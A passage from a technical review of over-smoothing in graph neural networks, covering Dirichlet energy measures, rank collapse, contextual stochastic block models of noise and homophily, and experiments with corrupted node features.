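Removing edges can slow the decline. Cai and Wang randomly deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the edges in several graphs and compared the energy of low-frequency signals after zero, one and two rounds. Energy was higher with fewer edges in nearly all cases; the exceptions were on Cora and CiteSeer, another citation network. However, it was already higher before any smoothing, and deleting edges changes the Laplacian that defines the energy, so part of the rise comes from the measure rather than from slower smoothing.

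### Large weights

When s exceeds 1/μ, the upper limit grows with depth and the theorem no longer implies collapse. According to Roth and Liebig, earlier researchers took this to mean that large weights might drive nodes far apart, which they called over-separation. Roth and Liebig argue that large weights mostly change the scale of the features, not their shape.

Their argument is easiest to see in a network without ReLUs. Let the row c_k hold the amount of pattern k in each of the original features. After L layers, this row has become

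(1−λ_k)^L c_k W_1 W_2 … W_L

The product of weight matrices is the same for every pattern, but the factor (1−λ_k)^L is largest for the zero-frequency one, so that pattern comes to dominate unless the weights cancel it. Roth and Liebig prove that the normalized energy, E(X)/‖X‖², goes to zero in probability however large the weights are. The limit on s in Cai and Wang's theorem is therefore needed for the energy itself to go to zero, but in a linear network the relative differences between nodes shrink without it.

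Suppose training finds the exceptional weights, which exactly cancel the zero-frequency part of the clean features. The network then keeps its other patterns and avoids collapse. But an error at one node almost always contains some of the zero-frequency pattern, and the weights need not cancel that part. Relative to the slowest-fading of the other patterns, this uncancelled part grows by a factor of 1/μ per layer. If μ is 2/3, it grows about 3,300-fold over 20 layers. Roth and Liebig note that slight changes in the input can break the cancellation, and they consider such weights hard to find by gradient descent. Such a network would have high normalized energy on clean data and be extremely sensitive to corrupted features.

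### High-frequency-dominated dynamics

A residual connection offers a more stable way to avoid collapse. *Understanding Convolution on Graphs via Energies*, by Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (first posted in 2022), studies networks that use the same symmetric weight matrix in every layer. Such a matrix has certain combinations of features that it only multiplies by a number w. If each layer adds its result to its input, so that X becomes X + PXW, then a pattern of frequency λ in such a combination grows by the factor

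1 + w(1−λ)

With w = 1 the factor is 2−λ, which is largest at zero frequency. With w = −1 it is λ, so the zero-frequency pattern disappears after one layer and the highest-frequency pattern is amplified most. Di Giovanni and colleagues call a network high-frequency dominated if its normalized energy tends to the highest frequency instead of zero.

When no w is larger than 1 in absolute value, negative weights make the highest frequency dominate only if the absolute value of the most negative w, multiplied by λ_max − 1, exceeds the most positive w. On Cora, where λ_max is about 1.5, the most negative w must be more than twice as large in absolute value as the most positive one. Without the residual connection, the factor is w(1−λ), so changing w does not change the balance between frequencies.

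How these dynamics affect corrupted features depends on the frequencies of the class signal. On a path of three nodes with alternating features 1, −1, 1, about 94 per cent of the signal's squared length is at the highest frequency, 7/6, compared with 21 per cent for an error at an end node and 57 per cent for an error at the middle node. A network that amplifies this frequency therefore strengthens the signal relative to the error. If the class signal varied slowly across the graph, the same network would strengthen the error relative to the signal, although the Dirichlet energy would be high in both cases.

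High energy also doesn't guarantee rich representations. If a single high-frequency pattern dominates, every node's representation is a multiple of the same vector, as after ordinary over-smoothing, except that some of the multiples are negative.

Roth and Liebig call this wider problem rank collapse. The rank of a feature matrix is its number of independent rows, and in a linear network it falls towards 1 when a single pattern dominates. In *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, Roth (2025) treats over-smoothing as the special case in which the dominant pattern is smooth. According to Roth, rank collapse happens because each layer amplifies the same pattern in every feature and repeated layers make that pattern increasingly dominant.

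A layer can avoid the first property by adding two or more smoothing steps with different edge weights and different weight matrices. Roth and Liebig tested this with ReLUs on nine node classification datasets. They trained eight-layer networks on the labels of all nodes to see whether the networks could fit those labels. The version with two learned sets of edge weights fitted them almost perfectly within 250 training steps. Versions with one set took longer and were often unstable. This is evidence that rank collapse makes deep networks hard to train, but the experiment didn't test accuracy on unseen nodes or robustness to corruption.

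### The dispute over measurement

Rusch, Bronstein and Mishra (2023), in *A Survey on Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to settle what counts as over-smoothing. They define it as the exponential decline to zero of a measure that satisfies two axioms:

- The measure is zero exactly when all nodes have identical features.
- The measure of a sum of two feature matrices is at most the sum of their measures.

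The square root of the Dirichlet energy computed with the unnormalized Laplacian, D−A, satisfies both axioms. Rusch and colleagues describe scaling by degree as an equivalent choice, but Bison and Sperduti prove that the degree-scaled energy violates the first axiom whenever nodes differ in degree. They consider the degree-scaled energy the right one for GCNs, so they think the axiom is wrong.

The meaning of a falling energy curve depends on which Laplacian defines the energy. If node degrees differ, a GCN can bring the D−A energy to zero only by shrinking the features to zero, which Bison and Sperduti call over-shrinking. They fault *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) for using this mismatched energy and then attributing over-smoothing to layers that shrink their inputs.

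Over-smoothing can happen without over-shrinking. Bison and Sperduti separated the two effects by smoothing features 50 times without weights. On a 37-node graph from ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs, the norm of the features levelled off at around 10 while the matching Dirichlet energy kept falling. On the largest connected part of Cora, the norm also settled above zero as the energy fell.

Over-shrinking can also happen in untrained networks, and it lowers the matching energy too. Neither P nor the ReLU increases the norm of the features, so the features go to zero if the norms of all the weight matrices are below a constant less than 1. Roth and Liebig measured this on Cora with randomly weighted versions of a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), which computes edge weights from the features, and GraphSAGE, another common design. The energy fell to zero together with the squared norm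 of the features. When they doubled the weights, neither went to zero. They conclude that the norm can obscure what the energy is meant to measure, and Roth later attributed the contradictory definitions of over-smoothing to vanishing norms.

This casts some doubt on experiments that use only the unnormalized energy. Rusch and colleagues passed random features through the same three kinds of network on three graphs, and the energy fell to the limit of numerical precision within 64 layers. Shrinking features could explain much of that fall. But the mean average distance, which compares the angles between adjacent nodes' features and ignores their size, also fell exponentially, so the features also became more alike in direction.

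Dividing the energy by ‖X‖² removes the effect of scale but breaks the second axiom. For example, two adjacent nodes with features 11 and 9 have a D−A energy of 4 and a squared norm of 202, so their normalized energy is about 0.02. With features −10 and −10, their normalized energy is 0. Adding the two pairs gives 1 and −1, whose normalized energy is 2, more than the two separate values combined. The same construction rules out any continuous measure that ignores scale, so the axioms exclude the measures that could be used to distinguish smoothing from shrinking.

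Guan and Shi extend Dirichlet energy to a measure of order m, which adds up λ^m c² over the non-zero frequencies. Order 1 is Dirichlet energy, order 0 is the squared distance from the zero-frequency pattern, and order 2 is the squared size of the change that one more round of smoothing would make. Higher orders give more weight to sharp differences. For the features 1, 0, 0 on the three-node path, the highest frequency accounts for 30 per cent of the measure at order 0, 50 per cent at order 1 and 70 per cent at order 2.

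On any fixed connected graph, however, all these measures go to zero together, because each is at most a constant times any other. They also all depend on the scale of the features. Guan and Shi found that the order-2 measure fell below 10^(−14) in GCNs and GATs with 256 layers, but their plotted curve for Cora comes from an untrained network, where shrinking features probably contribute to the drop.

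Other researchers measure a continuous version of rank, because tiny differences between rows can keep the exact rank high. This numerical rank is the sum of the squared singular values of X divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when every row is a multiple of the same row, and rescaling X doesn't change it. If the weights are non-negative, it provably goes to 1 for many nonlinear functions, however large the weights are. Bison and Sperduti agree that convergence to a single pattern is the real loss, but they would measure it with the energy that matches the network.

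| Measure | Reaches its minimum when | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy under D−A | All nodes have equal features | Yes |
| Energy under I−P | Features are proportional to √(d_i+1) | Yes |
| Energy under I−P, divided by ‖X‖² | Features are proportional to √(d_i+1) | No |
| Mean average distance | Adjacent nodes' features point the same way | No |
| Numerical rank | All rows are multiples of one row | No |

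The scale of node representations also matters. In *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing*, Kelesis, Fotakis and Paliouras (2025) measured the norms of node representations and the angles between class averages. Networks with norms close to zero could not learn. Networks with large enough norms and sufficient capacity reached competitive accuracy even when the angles were small. A representation can therefore look badly over-smoothed when measured by angle and still support good predictions.

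### Keeping energy high with noise

Another way to keep the energy from falling is to add noise. Chehreghani (2026), in *Persistent Gaussian Perturbations Prevent Oversmoothing in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, studies a network that applies the same update F over and over and adds fresh random noise each time:

H(t+1) = F(H(t)) + σ Ξ(t)

H(t) contains the features after t rounds, the entries of Ξ(t) are independent with variance 1, and σ is the noise strength. The main assumption is that F is a contraction, meaning that, ignoring any shift shared by all nodes, it reduces the distance between any two sets of features to at most α times what it was, for a fixed α below 1. The features then converge to a fixed probability distribution instead of a fixed value.

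The energy stays positive because each round adds new differences. With N nodes and q features per node, fresh noise has an expected squared distance of σ²(N−1)q from the average over nodes. Whatever F leaves of the earlier differences can only add to this. Dividing by the number of edges, as Chehreghani does, gives an expected energy of at least

λ_2 σ² (N−1) q / (number of edges)

where λ_2 is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of D−A. The printed theorem has a further factor of 1/(1−α²), but this comes from reversing an inequality in the proof. With that factor, the expression for the squared distance is an upper limit, not a lower one. The corrected bound is smaller but still positive, so the energy can't vanish.

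Simulations agree with this result. Chehreghani ran a linear version for 250 rounds on a random graph of 100 nodes, with 16 features per node and α set to 0.95. Without noise the energy fell towards zero, and with noise it levelled off at a value that rose with σ. In a recurrent GCN with ReLUs, the final energy was almost exactly proportional to σ². The fall in energy without noise reflects shrinking as well as smoothing, though, because multiplying by 0.95 in each of 250 rounds reduces any pattern to less than three millionths of its original size.

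The remaining energy can be unrelated to the data. The proof shows that the differences between nodes converge to the same distribution from every starting point, so the initial differences eventually have no effect. On the six-node cycle, for example, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every node after each round of smoothing makes the expected energy approach 4.7σ², whatever the original features were. The class signal still disappears at the usual rate.

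Such a network does not over-smooth by the energy definition, yet its final node differences contain no information about the classes. Errors in the original features do not affect these differences either, because the network retains no information about those errors. Chehreghani does not settle how energy relates to accuracy. Rusch and colleagues had already concluded that avoiding over-smoothing is necessary but not sufficient for a deep network to be useful.

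### What an energy curve can show about robustness

A homophilic class signal has low energy from the start, so low energy doesn't imply that the signal has been lost. Suppose a graph has two groups of ten nodes, with an edge between every pair of nodes in the same group and a single edge joining the groups. If one group has feature 1 and the other −1, the classes are perfectly distinct, but the normalized energy is only 0.018. An error confined to one node that isn't on the joining edge has a normalized energy of 0.9. When the energy of noisy features falls steeply on this graph, most of the initial decline is noise being removed.

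The normalized energy, e, is better compared with the smallest non-zero frequency, λ_min, than with zero, because the share of the features' squared length outside the zero-frequency pattern is at most e/λ_min. If e is far below λ_min, almost everything that distinguishes nodes, apart from their degree, must have become small relative to the features as a whole. This conclusion doesn't follow when e is about λ_min or more. On the graph with two groups, λ_min is no more than 0.018, so a normalized energy of 0.018 is compatible with no collapse at all.

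Even a full energy curve isn't enough to distinguish signal from error. Suppose the features on the six-node cycle are the sum of a slow pattern, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, and an alternating one, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. Each round of smoothing reduces the slow pattern to two thirds of its size and the alternating one to a third, with its signs reversed. The energy curve is the same whichever pattern is the class signal, but the size of the signal relative to the error doubles every round if the signal is the slow pattern and halves if it is the alternating one.

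The energy theorem also does not directly limit the effect of an error in a network with ReLUs. It bounds the energy of the features, but the effect of an error is the difference between the features in a clean run and a corrupted one, and a ReLU can raise the energy of that difference. For example, suppose two adjacent nodes of equal degree have features 1 and −1, and an error adds 0.5 to both. Before the ReLU, the error has zero energy because it is the same at both nodes. After the ReLU, the clean features are 1 and 0 and the corrupted ones are 1.5 and 0, so the error is 0.5 at one node and 0 at the other, and its energy is positive.

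If the Dirichlet energy goes to zero in both runs, so does the energy of their difference. The error then approaches a pattern proportional to √(d_i+1) across the nodes i. This pattern has zero energy at any scale, so the error can still be any size.

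## Statistical models of noise, class signal and neighbour similarity

Unlike an energy curve, a statistical model can separate class signal from error, because it specifies in advance which part of each feature is signal and which is error. Most of the models below are versions of the contextual stochastic block model, which draws each node's features from a distribution for the node's class and joins two nodes with one probability if they share a class and another if they don't. A version with two classes and a single feature is enough to work out when smoothing helps.

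### One round of averaging

Suppose the true feature is m in one class and −m in the other, and each node's observed feature includes independent noise with variance v. Each node has d neighbours, and a fraction h of them share its class. Before smoothing, the signal-to-noise ratio is m²/v.

One round of smoothing replaces a node's feature with the average of d+1 values, its own and its neighbours'. (P does exactly this when all degrees are equal.) For a node in the first class, its own feature contributes m to the sum, same-class neighbours contribute dhm and the others contribute −d(1−h)m. The expected average is therefore

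m (1 + d(2h−1)) / (d+1)

The average of d+1 independent errors has variance v/(d+1), so one round multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

(1 + d(2h−1))² / (d+1)

The table gives results for nine neighbours. The last column is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when m² equals v. Without averaging, that rate is 15.9 per cent.

| Same-class fraction h | Expected average, first class | Signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by | Error rate after averaging (%) |
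|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82m | 6.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.46m | 2.12 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.28m | 0.78 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.10m | 0.10 | 37.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.26m | 0.68 | 20.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.62m | 3.84 | 2.5 |

Averaging hurts when h is between about 0.27 and 0.62. In an evenly mixed neighbourhood, the neighbours' class signals cancel, leaving only the node's own signal at a tenth of its strength, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about a third of its original value. When nearly all neighbours belong to the opposite class, the class averages swap signs but stay far apart, and a classifier trained on labelled nodes can learn the reversed rule. Opposite-class neighbours are still slightly less useful than same-class ones, because the node's own feature partly cancels their signal.

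*Beyond Fixed Depth* (Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan, 2025) derives the same formula for individual nodes, using each node's counts of same-class and opposite-class neighbours. Under heterophily, the multiplier depends strongly on the node's degree, d. If every neighbour belongs to the other class, the multiplier is (d−1)²/(d+1). This is 1/3 for two neighbours, 1 for three and 1.8 for four, but 0 for one neighbour, because the two nodes' features cancel.

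Their simulations are consistent with this. On synthetic graphs, a GCN did well when homophily was very high or very low, and worse in between. Under strong heterophily, accuracy rose when they stopped nodes with one or two neighbours from averaging, and it fell when they did the same to nodes with many neighbours.

The range of h in which averaging hurts also narrows as degree grows. It runs from 0 to 0.67 with three neighbours, but only from 0.44 to 0.55 with 99. A graph with an h of 0.6 is usually considered homophilic, but whether averaging helps its nodes depends on how many neighbours they have.

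### More classes and uneven neighbourhoods

With more than two classes, h is no longer enough to predict the effect of averaging. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, describe each class by its neighbourhood distribution, the list of fractions of its neighbours that belong to each class. If all classes have the same average degree D, one round multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio between two classes by about

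(D/2) × (squared distance between their neighbourhood distributions)

For two classes, this equals the earlier formula if the self-loop counts as a neighbour.

A graph with four equal classes, A, B, C and D, an average degree of 10 and no edges within any class is completely heterophilic (h = 0). If A links only to B and C only to D, any two classes' neighbourhood distributions have a squared distance of 2, and averaging raises the ratio tenfold for every pair of classes. If A and B instead both link equally to C and D, they have the same neighbourhood distribution, and averaging makes them indistinguishable.

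Nodes of the same class also differ in their neighbours, which adds noise to their averages even when every feature is exact. Suppose each of nine neighbours independently shares the node's class with probability 0.9. Some nodes will have nine neighbours of their own class and others six or seven, which adds 0.032m² to the variance of the averages. If m² equals v, the ratio then rises by a factor of 5.1 instead of 6.7. Wang and colleagues prove that such inconsistency between neighbourhoods has the same effect as lowering the average degree.

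### Errors that do not average out

When h is 0.9, the ten values in the average have an expected sum of 8.2m, so an error of −c at one neighbour reverses the sign of the expected average only if c exceeds 8.2m. When h is 0.6, the expected sum is 2.8m, so c only has to exceed 2.8m. The same limits apply to an error in the node's own feature, because all ten values have the same weight. Without smoothing, an error in that feature would only have to exceed m to reverse its expected sign.

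At h = 0.5, the sum is m. Smoothing then gives the node no extra protection from its own errors, but exposes it to errors of the same size at any of its nine neighbours. The damage from one corrupted neighbour therefore depends heavily on the clean neighbours, which provide the margin.

Averaging partly cancels independent errors, because some are positive and some negative, but it does not reduce a bias that neighbours share. Such a bias could arise if the same faulty scanner digitised a group of related papers. If a node and its neighbours all have an error of −b, their average also moves by −b, while averaging shrinks the class mean. The sign of the average therefore reverses once b exceeds 0.82m at h = 0.9 or 0.28m at h = 0.6, compared with m without smoothing. Averaging makes the node more vulnerable to shared bias, even on a strongly homophilic graph.

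Real errors may fall between these cases. If any two errors in the neighbourhood have correlation r, the variance of their average is

v (r + (1−r)/(d+1))

With nine neighbours and a homophily h of 0.9, averaging improves the signal-to-noise ratio as long as the correlation r between errors is below about 0.64. With an h of 0.7, it stops helping when r reaches 0.12. So on a moderately homophilic graph, smoothing helps only if errors are almost independent.

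### Noise shrinks first, then the classes merge

Each further round reduces both the noise and the gap between the classes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, call these the denoising effect and the mixing effect, and define over-smoothing as the point where mixing starts to dominate. They study a two-class model with plain averaging and no self-loops. If p is the probability of an edge within a class and q the probability between classes, L rounds multiply the gap between the class means by about

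((p−q)/(p+q))^L

Each round multiplies the gap between the class means by 2h−1, so after L rounds the gap is (2h−1)^L times its original size, where h = p/(p+q) if the classes are equally large. The noise variance at first falls by a factor of roughly the average degree per round, but it can never go below v/N, the lowest variance possible for an average over all N nodes, where v is the initial noise variance of each node.

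Averaging reduces noise only while each round adds nodes that have not yet been included. In these random graphs, a node reaches all the others within a few rounds. Wu, Chen and colleagues show that denoising stops after on the order of log N / log(log N) rounds, where N is the number of nodes. For a million nodes, this expression is between 5 and 8, depending on the base of the logarithm.

The table applies these limits to a graph of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each. It gives the largest factor by which smoothing can multiply the signal-to-noise ratio, with a cut-off fixed at zero, if every node has exactly nine same-class neighbours (h = 0.9) or exactly seven (h = 0.7). The values for the first four rounds come from counting walks in a tree, where neighbourhoods overlap as little as possible. Those for later rounds come from the limit v/N.

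| Rounds | Upper limit at h = 0.9 | Upper limit at h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 107 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 0.00001 |
| 16 | 0.8 | below 0.00001 |

Smoothing can help for up to 15 rounds at h = 0.9, but at h = 0.7 one round is best and three are worse than none. A network can therefore over-smooth after three rounds on one graph and still benefit from ten on another with the same size and degree.

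Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic graphs of 2,000 nodes. Their bounds predicted the best depth accurately, and stronger communities delayed over-smoothing. When they added a learned weight to each layer, accuracy began to fall after fewer layers. In a network with one feature per layer, such weights scale signal and noise equally, so they should not affect the best possible accuracy. The researchers attribute the earlier fall to the difficulty of training deep networks, so smoothing is not always the only reason accuracy falls with depth.

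A residual connection slows both mixing and denoising. Suppose each round adds back a tenth of the original features, with h = 0.9 as before. The gap between the classes then never falls below 36 per cent of its original size, but each node keeps at least a tenth of its own noise. In the long run, the signal-to-noise ratio can rise by a factor of at most 12.8, whereas two rounds without the residual connection raise it by a factor of 21.6 if neighbourhoods barely overlap. In the synthetic tests, the residual design lost less accuracy at large depths, but its best accuracy was lower than that of plain averaging on large graphs and on graphs with strong communities.

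### Random edges and shared shifts

Gains as large as 59 or 147 require every node to have the same mix of neighbours. *Sharp Bounds for Poly-GNNs and the Effect of Graph Noise* (Vinas and Amini, 2024) analyses graphs with random edges. It distinguishes feature noise from graph noise, the variation that comes from each node's particular set of edges. On a large enough graph, a deeper network separates the classes at the same rate as a network with one round of averaging, because graph noise dominates after the first round and further averaging doesn't remove it.

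In the example with ten neighbours, if each neighbour shares the node's class with probability 0.9, the signal-to-noise ratio after one round is at most 17.8, even with perfect features. On a tree, a second round raises this limit only to about 21, because a node with an unusual set of neighbours receives their unusual average again in each round, in proportion to the signal. Most of the protection against independent noise can therefore come from the first round or two.

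The limit v/N arises because, after many rounds, every node has the same weighted average of all the errors, so the remaining noise shifts all nodes equally. As on the six-node cycle, this shift makes a fixed cut-off less accurate, but not necessarily one learned from the same noisy features. This probably explains an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who find that classes can remain separable under over-smoothing in sufficiently dense graphs. In their analysis, differences between nodes shrink exponentially but keep their relative sizes, and accuracy eventually falls because floating-point precision is limited.

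### Smoothing with partly hidden information

Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, proves that some smoothing can help before too much destroys the signal. The proof uses a model without measurement errors, in which each node has a hidden position and its features reveal only part of that position. Every pair of nodes has an edge whose weight decreases as the distance between their positions grows, so the graph contains information that the features lack.

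For classification, the hidden positions form two clusters. One round of averaging moves each node about halfway towards the centre of its cluster. This cuts the variance within each class to a quarter, while the class means hardly move if the clusters are far enough apart. For example, if the visible class means are 1 and −1, the variance within each class is 1, and the penalty on large weights is negligible, Keriven's formula for linear regression on the labels gives a mean squared error of 0.5 before smoothing and 0.2 after one round. With more rounds, the clusters move together and the benefit disappears.

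Keriven also gives a case where any smoothing hurts. The visible feature is an equal mix of two hidden coordinates, and the task is to predict a value that depends on only one. If the relevant coordinate has variance 2 and the other 0.5, one round of smoothing lowers the unexplained share of the variation from 20 to 6 per cent. If the relevant coordinate has variance 0.5 and the other 1, the unexplained share rises from 67 to 82 per cent. Smoothing shrinks the coordinate with less variation faster, whether or not it is useful. Keriven describes the second case as a toy example of heterophily, since strongly linked nodes can have very different target values.

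The theorems require a very large graph, with a number of nodes that grows exponentially with the number of hidden coordinates. They also have little direct bearing on corrupted features, because the variation that smoothing removes here is real information about a node's position that is irrelevant to the task.

### The assumption of independent layers

Hevapathige and colleagues extend their one-round formula to L rounds by raising it to the power L. With nine neighbours and an h of 0.9, ten rounds would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 190 million. On a graph with 1,000 nodes, the noise variance cannot fall below v/N, so the improvement is at most a factor of 19 for the same shrinkage of the class gap. Their formula also cannot account for over-smoothing at a node that benefits from one round, because every further round would help by the same factor.

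The error comes from assuming that the nodes' features stay independent after each layer. After one round of averaging, two adjacent nodes have averaged over some of the same values, including each other's, so their remaining noise is correlated. A second round therefore removes less noise than the first.

Even a tree, the most favourable graph, violates the assumption. If each node has nine neighbours and a self-loop, two rounds of averaging leave 2.08 per cent of the noise variance, while the formula gives 1 per cent. In a group of ten nodes that all link to each other, the first round gives every node the same average, with a tenth of the original noise variance. The second round changes nothing, so the formula's result is too low by a factor of ten.

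Hevapathige and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their appendix and consider the assumption reasonable for networks of two or three layers. They also add two correction factors per node, one for signal and one for noise. Each factor is defined as the ratio of the actual change to the predicted change, so it measures the error but does not predict it. On the tree, the noise factor is 1 in the first round and 2.08 in the second, although the simplified formula treats it as constant.

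### The connectivity factor

The overlap between neighbourhoods can be measured directly. If w_ij is the total weight that node i gives to node j after smoothing, independent errors of variance v leave node i with an error variance of v times the sum of w_ij² over all j. Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, base their high-order graph connectivity factor on this sum:

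τ_i = n Σ_j w_ij² / (Σ_j w_ij)²

where n is the number of nodes. The factor τ for the whole graph is the largest τ_i. It is 1 when a node spreads its weight evenly over the entire graph, and n when the node has no neighbours. If the weights add up to one, a share τ_i/n of the noise variance remains. On the six-node cycle, τ falls from 6 to 2 after one round and to 1.41 after two.

Their smoothing operation sums the features from several depths, weighting those after k rounds by a(1−a)^k. Among the small graphs they compare, denoising is strongest when every node links to every other. A star with the same number of nodes does worse because its centre receives too much of the weight. Larger graphs do better than small ones with a similar structure.

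They then prove that a linear model trained on noisy features performs almost as well on clean features as the best model trained on clean ones, with a gap of order τ log(n)/n plus a term for unfinished training. The result assumes that τ/n goes to zero as the graph grows. But every node keeps at least a fraction a of its own feature, so τ/n is at least a², and the assumption can hold only if a also goes to zero.

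Another problem is that a lemma behind the theorem, as printed, bounds the sum of squared errors over all nodes and features by a quantity of order τ log(n)/n. But when the weights add up to one, that sum has an expected value of at least v per feature, however large the graph is. The bound fits a single entry of the error matrix, so it is safer to read the theorem as describing noise at a typical node than total noise.

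The connectivity factor also leaves out the class signal. A graph with all possible edges has the lowest τ, but one round of averaging on it gives every node the same features. Low τ is good for robustness only if the neighbours being averaged belong to the same class.

### Signal, noise and global sensitivity

Rubin and colleagues include both sides by splitting each feature into a class signal, a shift shared by all nodes and independent noise at each node. Besides the signal and noise sensitivities described earlier, they define global sensitivity, the response to the shared shift. In a linear network, all three follow from the weights w_ij, apart from a common factor:

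- Signal sensitivity is the sum over classes of the squared total weight on each class.
- Noise sensitivity is the sum of the squared weights on individual nodes.
- Global sensitivity is the square of the total weight.

If a node has nine neighbours and h is 0.9, one round gives a total weight of 0.91 to the node's own class and 0.09 to the other. The node's signal sensitivity is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.84, its noise sensitivity is 0.1 and its global sensitivity is 1.

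Let ρ be the share of the non-class variance that comes from independent noise. Smoothing improves the signal-to-noise ratio, as Rubin and colleagues define it, if

signal sensitivity > ρ × noise sensitivity + (1−ρ) × global sensitivity

Averaging reduces the variance of the first kind of error to a tenth of its original value but doesn't reduce the second kind, so the benefit depends on which kind is larger.

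They tested the condition on two-class graphs with 500 nodes, an average degree of 10 and values of h from 0 to 1. For each node, they compared the accuracy of a two-layer GCN with that of a linear classifier that ignores the links. For 80 to 90 per cent of nodes, the condition correctly indicated whether the GCN did better.

In these tests, the shared shift and the independent noise had equal variance, so ρ was 0.5. With two classes and equal degrees, the condition at ρ = 0.5 holds exactly when averaging improves the ratio in the first table. At other values of ρ the two can disagree, because Rubin and colleagues treat the class means as random and count any variation they cause as signal, even when it is the same at every node. With only independent noise, nine neighbours and an h of 0.5, their ratio rises fivefold while the ratio based on the gap between the classes falls to a tenth of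 its original value. The test results therefore support the condition for this mix of errors but don't show that it works for independent noise alone.

The theorem also uses a linear approximation for features close to zero. A large error in a network with ReLUs can fall outside it.

### Higher-order homophily

Averaged over all nodes, the signal sensitivity of a linear network with L layers equals what Rubin and colleagues call higher-order homophily of order 2L. It is the total weight that walks of 2L steps place on nodes of the starting node's class. For sparse random graphs with k equal classes and a fairly high average degree, homophily of order ℓ is approximately

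1/k + ((k−1)/k) × ((kh−1)/(k−1))^ℓ

With two classes, this becomes ½ + ½(2h−1)^ℓ. A two-layer network depends on order 4, where the value is about 0.70 at h = 0.9, 0.51 at h = 0.7 and 0.5 at h = 0.5. The values at h = 0.1 and h = 0.9 are the same because an even number of steps between opposite classes leads back to the starting class. As depth grows, the signal sensitivity approaches one half at every h except 0 and 1, while global sensitivity stays at about 1. An over-smoothed network therefore responds to a shared shift at least as strongly as before, while retaining less and less class signal.

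For a GCN with ReLUs and weight matrices of fixed size, higher-order homophily sets an upper limit on signal sensitivity. The accuracy of two-layer GCNs on two-class synthetic graphs followed the expected U shape, at 91.5 per cent for h = 0.35, 85.5 per cent for 0.5 and 92.1 per cent for 0.65. Rubin and colleagues then repeatedly replaced the edges with ones chosen using predicted labels, to raise higher-order homophily. Accuracy rose to about 99 per cent at every starting value of h, which is good evidence that mixed neighbourhoods had been the main obstacle.

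### Which corruption the models cover

| Model | Errors it includes |
|---|---|
| Hevapathige and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Independent noise on every node |
| Wang and colleagues; Vinas and Amini | Independent noise and variation in neighbours' classes |
| Keriven | Coordinates missing from every node's features |
| Liu and colleagues | Independent noise with a mean of zero |
| Rubin and colleagues | Independent noise and a shift shared by all nodes |

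None of them directly covers abnormal features at a few nodes, where the weight on each corrupted node matters rather than an average over random errors.

Values missing at random can fit the simplest model. Suppose half the nodes lose their feature and receive a zero, which lies midway between the class means. If m² equals v, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1 to 0.33. The filled-in features are still independent given the classes, so one round of smoothing with nine neighbours and an h of 0.9 still multiplies the ratio by 6.72, to 2.24. A classifier therefore does better with half the features and smoothing than with all the features and no smoothing. The calculation does not apply if whole neighbourhoods lose their features together, or if values are more likely to be missing in one class.

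Flipped word features are a less obvious exception because their errors do not have a mean of zero, although Liu and colleagues treat them as a case of their theory. If each zero or one flips with probability p, a true value x becomes p + (1−2p)x on average. The flips therefore add the same shift, p, to every average and shrink the class signal to 80 per cent of its size when p is 0.1 and to 20 per cent when p is 0.4. Smoothing reduces the random variation around these averages, but it can't restore the lost signal.

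Deliberate changes fit the noise model worst, because denoising relies on errors cancelling and an attacker can choose errors that don't. If the attacker can change every feature by up to b, giving a whole neighbourhood the same error reverses the sign of the average at h = 0.6 once b exceeds 0.28m. Ten errors of that size with random signs would typically move the average by only about 0.09m.

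## Experiments that corrupt node features

In the statistical models, smoothing first reduces the effect of errors in a node's own features and later removes the information about its class. In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (2021), Liu, Ding and colleagues had already found much the same pattern in trained networks. In three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), they replaced all the features of a random 10 per cent of the nodes with draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. They measured accuracy separately on these abnormal nodes and on the remaining, normal ones, at depths of up to 16, and averaged the results over ten random choices of abnormal nodes.

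This corruption is severe because an abnormal node loses all its own information and gains an error much larger than ordinary features. On Cora, a row of 1,433 such random numbers has a length of about 38, roughly nine times that of the feature vector for a paper containing 18 of the listed words (√18, or about 4.2).

The comparison covered GCN, GCNII and APPNP, each with and without residual connections. In GCN and GCNII, every extra layer adds a round of smoothing and a learned weight matrix. APPNP starts with a fixed two-layer network, and extra depth adds only smoothing, so it isolates the effect of smoothing most clearly.

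### Depth and residual connections

Without residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes fell once GCN and GCNII had more than two layers and APPNP more than ten rounds. Accuracy on abnormal nodes rose strongly with depth before declining. With residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth, except in GCN, for which Liu, Ding and colleagues consider that kind of connection unsuitable. But accuracy on abnormal nodes barely improved before it fell.

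Two results suggest that over-smoothing is not the main cause of vulnerability to abnormal features. Residual connections counteract over-smoothing, yet they hurt abnormal nodes. Accuracy on abnormal nodes was also still rising at depths where normal nodes were already losing accuracy, whereas extra depth should have hurt abnormal nodes from the start if over-smoothing were the main cause.

The eventual decline on abnormal nodes fits the claim better, because repeated smoothing removes the class signal that had been correcting them. But the experiment has no curves for clean data at the same depths, so the decline could be a general failure of deep networks rather than greater sensitivity to errors.

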